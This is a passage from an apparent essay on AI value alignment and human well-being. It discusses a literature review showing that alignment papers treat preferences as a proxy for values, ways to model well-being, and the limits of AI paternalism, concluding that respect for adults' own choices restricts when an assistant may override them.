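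They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The technical method involved maximising utility in 87% of the papers, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

The sample probably exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences, because three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. The sample also omits everything published after 2024. Some judgments were hard to make consistently. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their average kappa was 0.47 on whether a paper treated preferences or principles as the basis of values.

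The review also didn't examine whether researchers thought preferences make things good or only indicate what is good. A researcher who uses preferences as a stand-in for values may believe either, or may not have considered the question, so the 82% is not an estimate of how many think preferences make things good. The figure does suggest that many papers leave unclear what their preference data are supposed to be evidence of.

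### Ways to aim at well-being

One option is to combine people's choices with their stated reasons and their feelings. Going by her log, Ruth prefers the series, but she might say that she values the piano and report feeling happiest after talking to her sister. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes proposals to record why people hold a preference, partly so that a system can tell whether it arose from addiction or manipulation. This extra evidence helps most when the sources agree or when one explains another, as when Ruth says that she watches television because her hands hurt. When they conflict, an engineer still needs a theory of well-being to decide how to weigh them. A hedonist would give the most weight to Ruth's feelings, and a values-based theorist to her considered reasons.

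Another option is to learn how a person's values support one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, although we have never seen her near one. We infer this from more basic things she probably values, such as her health. In another of his examples, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. An IRL system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she values it only because it makes flu less likely.

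On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if it has no value in itself. A system that represented why she values the vaccine would predict that she would lose interest in it if she became immune, whereas a system that had learned only that vaccines are worth 15 to her would not predict this.

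This structure helps a subjectivist, who needs to know which things Ruth wants for themselves and which she wants as means. It would distinguish scales from pieces, which her behaviour alone could not do. However, the system needs evidence of what she believes as well as what she wants. The method also works better for scorpions than for cases like Joe's choice between cake and fruit, where a person's basic values compete and may have no settled weights. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, so his method is a way to discover them and doesn't require a model to ground anything.

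The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued in 2015 that governments, out of respect for people, should promote what those people see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. Governments should not base policy on any particular theory of well-being. This view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, gives weight to people's values about their own lives, not to all of their preferences, so the urge to watch another episode would not count by itself.

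Despite its name, pragmatic subjectivism is compatible with objectivism about well-being. An objectivist could reject John's belief that only what brings him closer to God benefits him, and still think that a public body should help him on his own terms. The same argument applies to a company whose assistant serves millions of people with different views of a good life. But many people have only vague views about what is good for them, and if the assistant helps them form clearer ones, it may end up promoting views that it gave them.

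Designers could instead use an objective list of goods. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about which ends are rational. Subjectivists could also use such a list as evidence of what is good for a person, with exceptions for people who have no interest in an item. But a list gives little help with ordinary choices. A list that includes both friendship and achievement does not determine whether Ruth should ring her sister tonight or practise.

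A designer who is unsure which theory is right could hedge, for example by choosing the option with the highest average value across the theories. Suppose that hedonism and a values-based theory seem equally likely. Hedonism assigns 6 to an evening of television and 4 to an evening at the piano, while the values-based theory assigns them 2 and 5. The piano then has the higher average, 4.5 compared with 4. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 3 doesn't change how it ranks the options, but doing this to hedonism alone raises the averages to 10 for television and 8.5 for the piano, which reverses the result. Neither theory determines how its units compare with the other's. Hedging is easier when it doesn't require this comparison, as when an option is bad on every plausible theory. A feed that leaves Ruth bored, regretful and short of sleep is probably such an option.

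### Acting against a person's choice

A system that aims at a person's well-being may have reason to act against that person's choices. Interfering with a choice for the chooser's own good is paternalism. Whether paternalism is ever justified depends partly on whether the choice was a mistake, but correctly identifying a mistake does not by itself give a system the right to prevent it.

The easiest cases involve false beliefs. If a thirsty man is about to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted, an assistant can tell him. If there is no time to explain, stopping him for a moment helps him do what he was trying to do. De Font-Reaulx raises a harder case, in which someone smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. He leaves open whether an AI system should help this person smoke. The system can start by giving him the evidence. If he understands it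 and still wants to smoke, his choice no longer rests on the false belief, and the case for treating it as a mistake is much weaker. If he refuses to believe the evidence, the system may still be right about his health, but preventing him from smoking would mean overruling his judgment.

In other cases, the person has already said what counts as a mistake. Someone who asks an assistant to end her screen time at ten has given it some authority to do so, even if she then wants to continue. But it is unclear whether the earlier choice should always prevail, since she may not have foreseen that a friend would write to her at five to ten. A reasonable design might let her cancel the limit, but only after a few minutes' wait.

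The assistant has much less authority if it discounts late-night choices by the company's standard rather than Ruth's. The company may also gain from how it decides which choices are mistakes. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, considers the objection that those with more power could use such advisers to manipulate their users, and answers that his proposed design should rule out third-party interference if people honour it. That condition is hard to meet when the company that profits from the adviser also controls it.

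The calculation about the choir depends only on who chooses more reliably, so it would let an assistant override any adult it expected to choose worse than itself. Many people think adults are entitled to make some of their own mistakes, even when someone else knows better. An engineer could add a bonus for letting Ruth decide, but a large enough expected benefit from overriding her would still outweigh it. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist this kind of weighing, and notes that it may be hard to guarantee that a system built to optimise something will respect them.

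Respect for people's choices also matters when they are not trying to benefit themselves. If Ruth gives money to famine relief and is worse off for it, an assistant that aimed only at her well-being would have a reason to hide the charity's appeals from her. It should not do so. Her donation is not good for her, but it is not a mistake either. Stealing, by contrast, might benefit her, but as Gabriel says, that would not entitle her, or an AI system acting for her, to steal.

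So some reasons to act on people's preferences don't depend on those preferences being good evidence of well-being. These reasons apply most clearly to competent adults making decisions about their own lives, and less to the toddler in the car, who cannot understand the journey well enough to decide whether to stop it. But that doesn't mean the manufacturer should decide what is good for the child, since that is ordinarily up to the parents.
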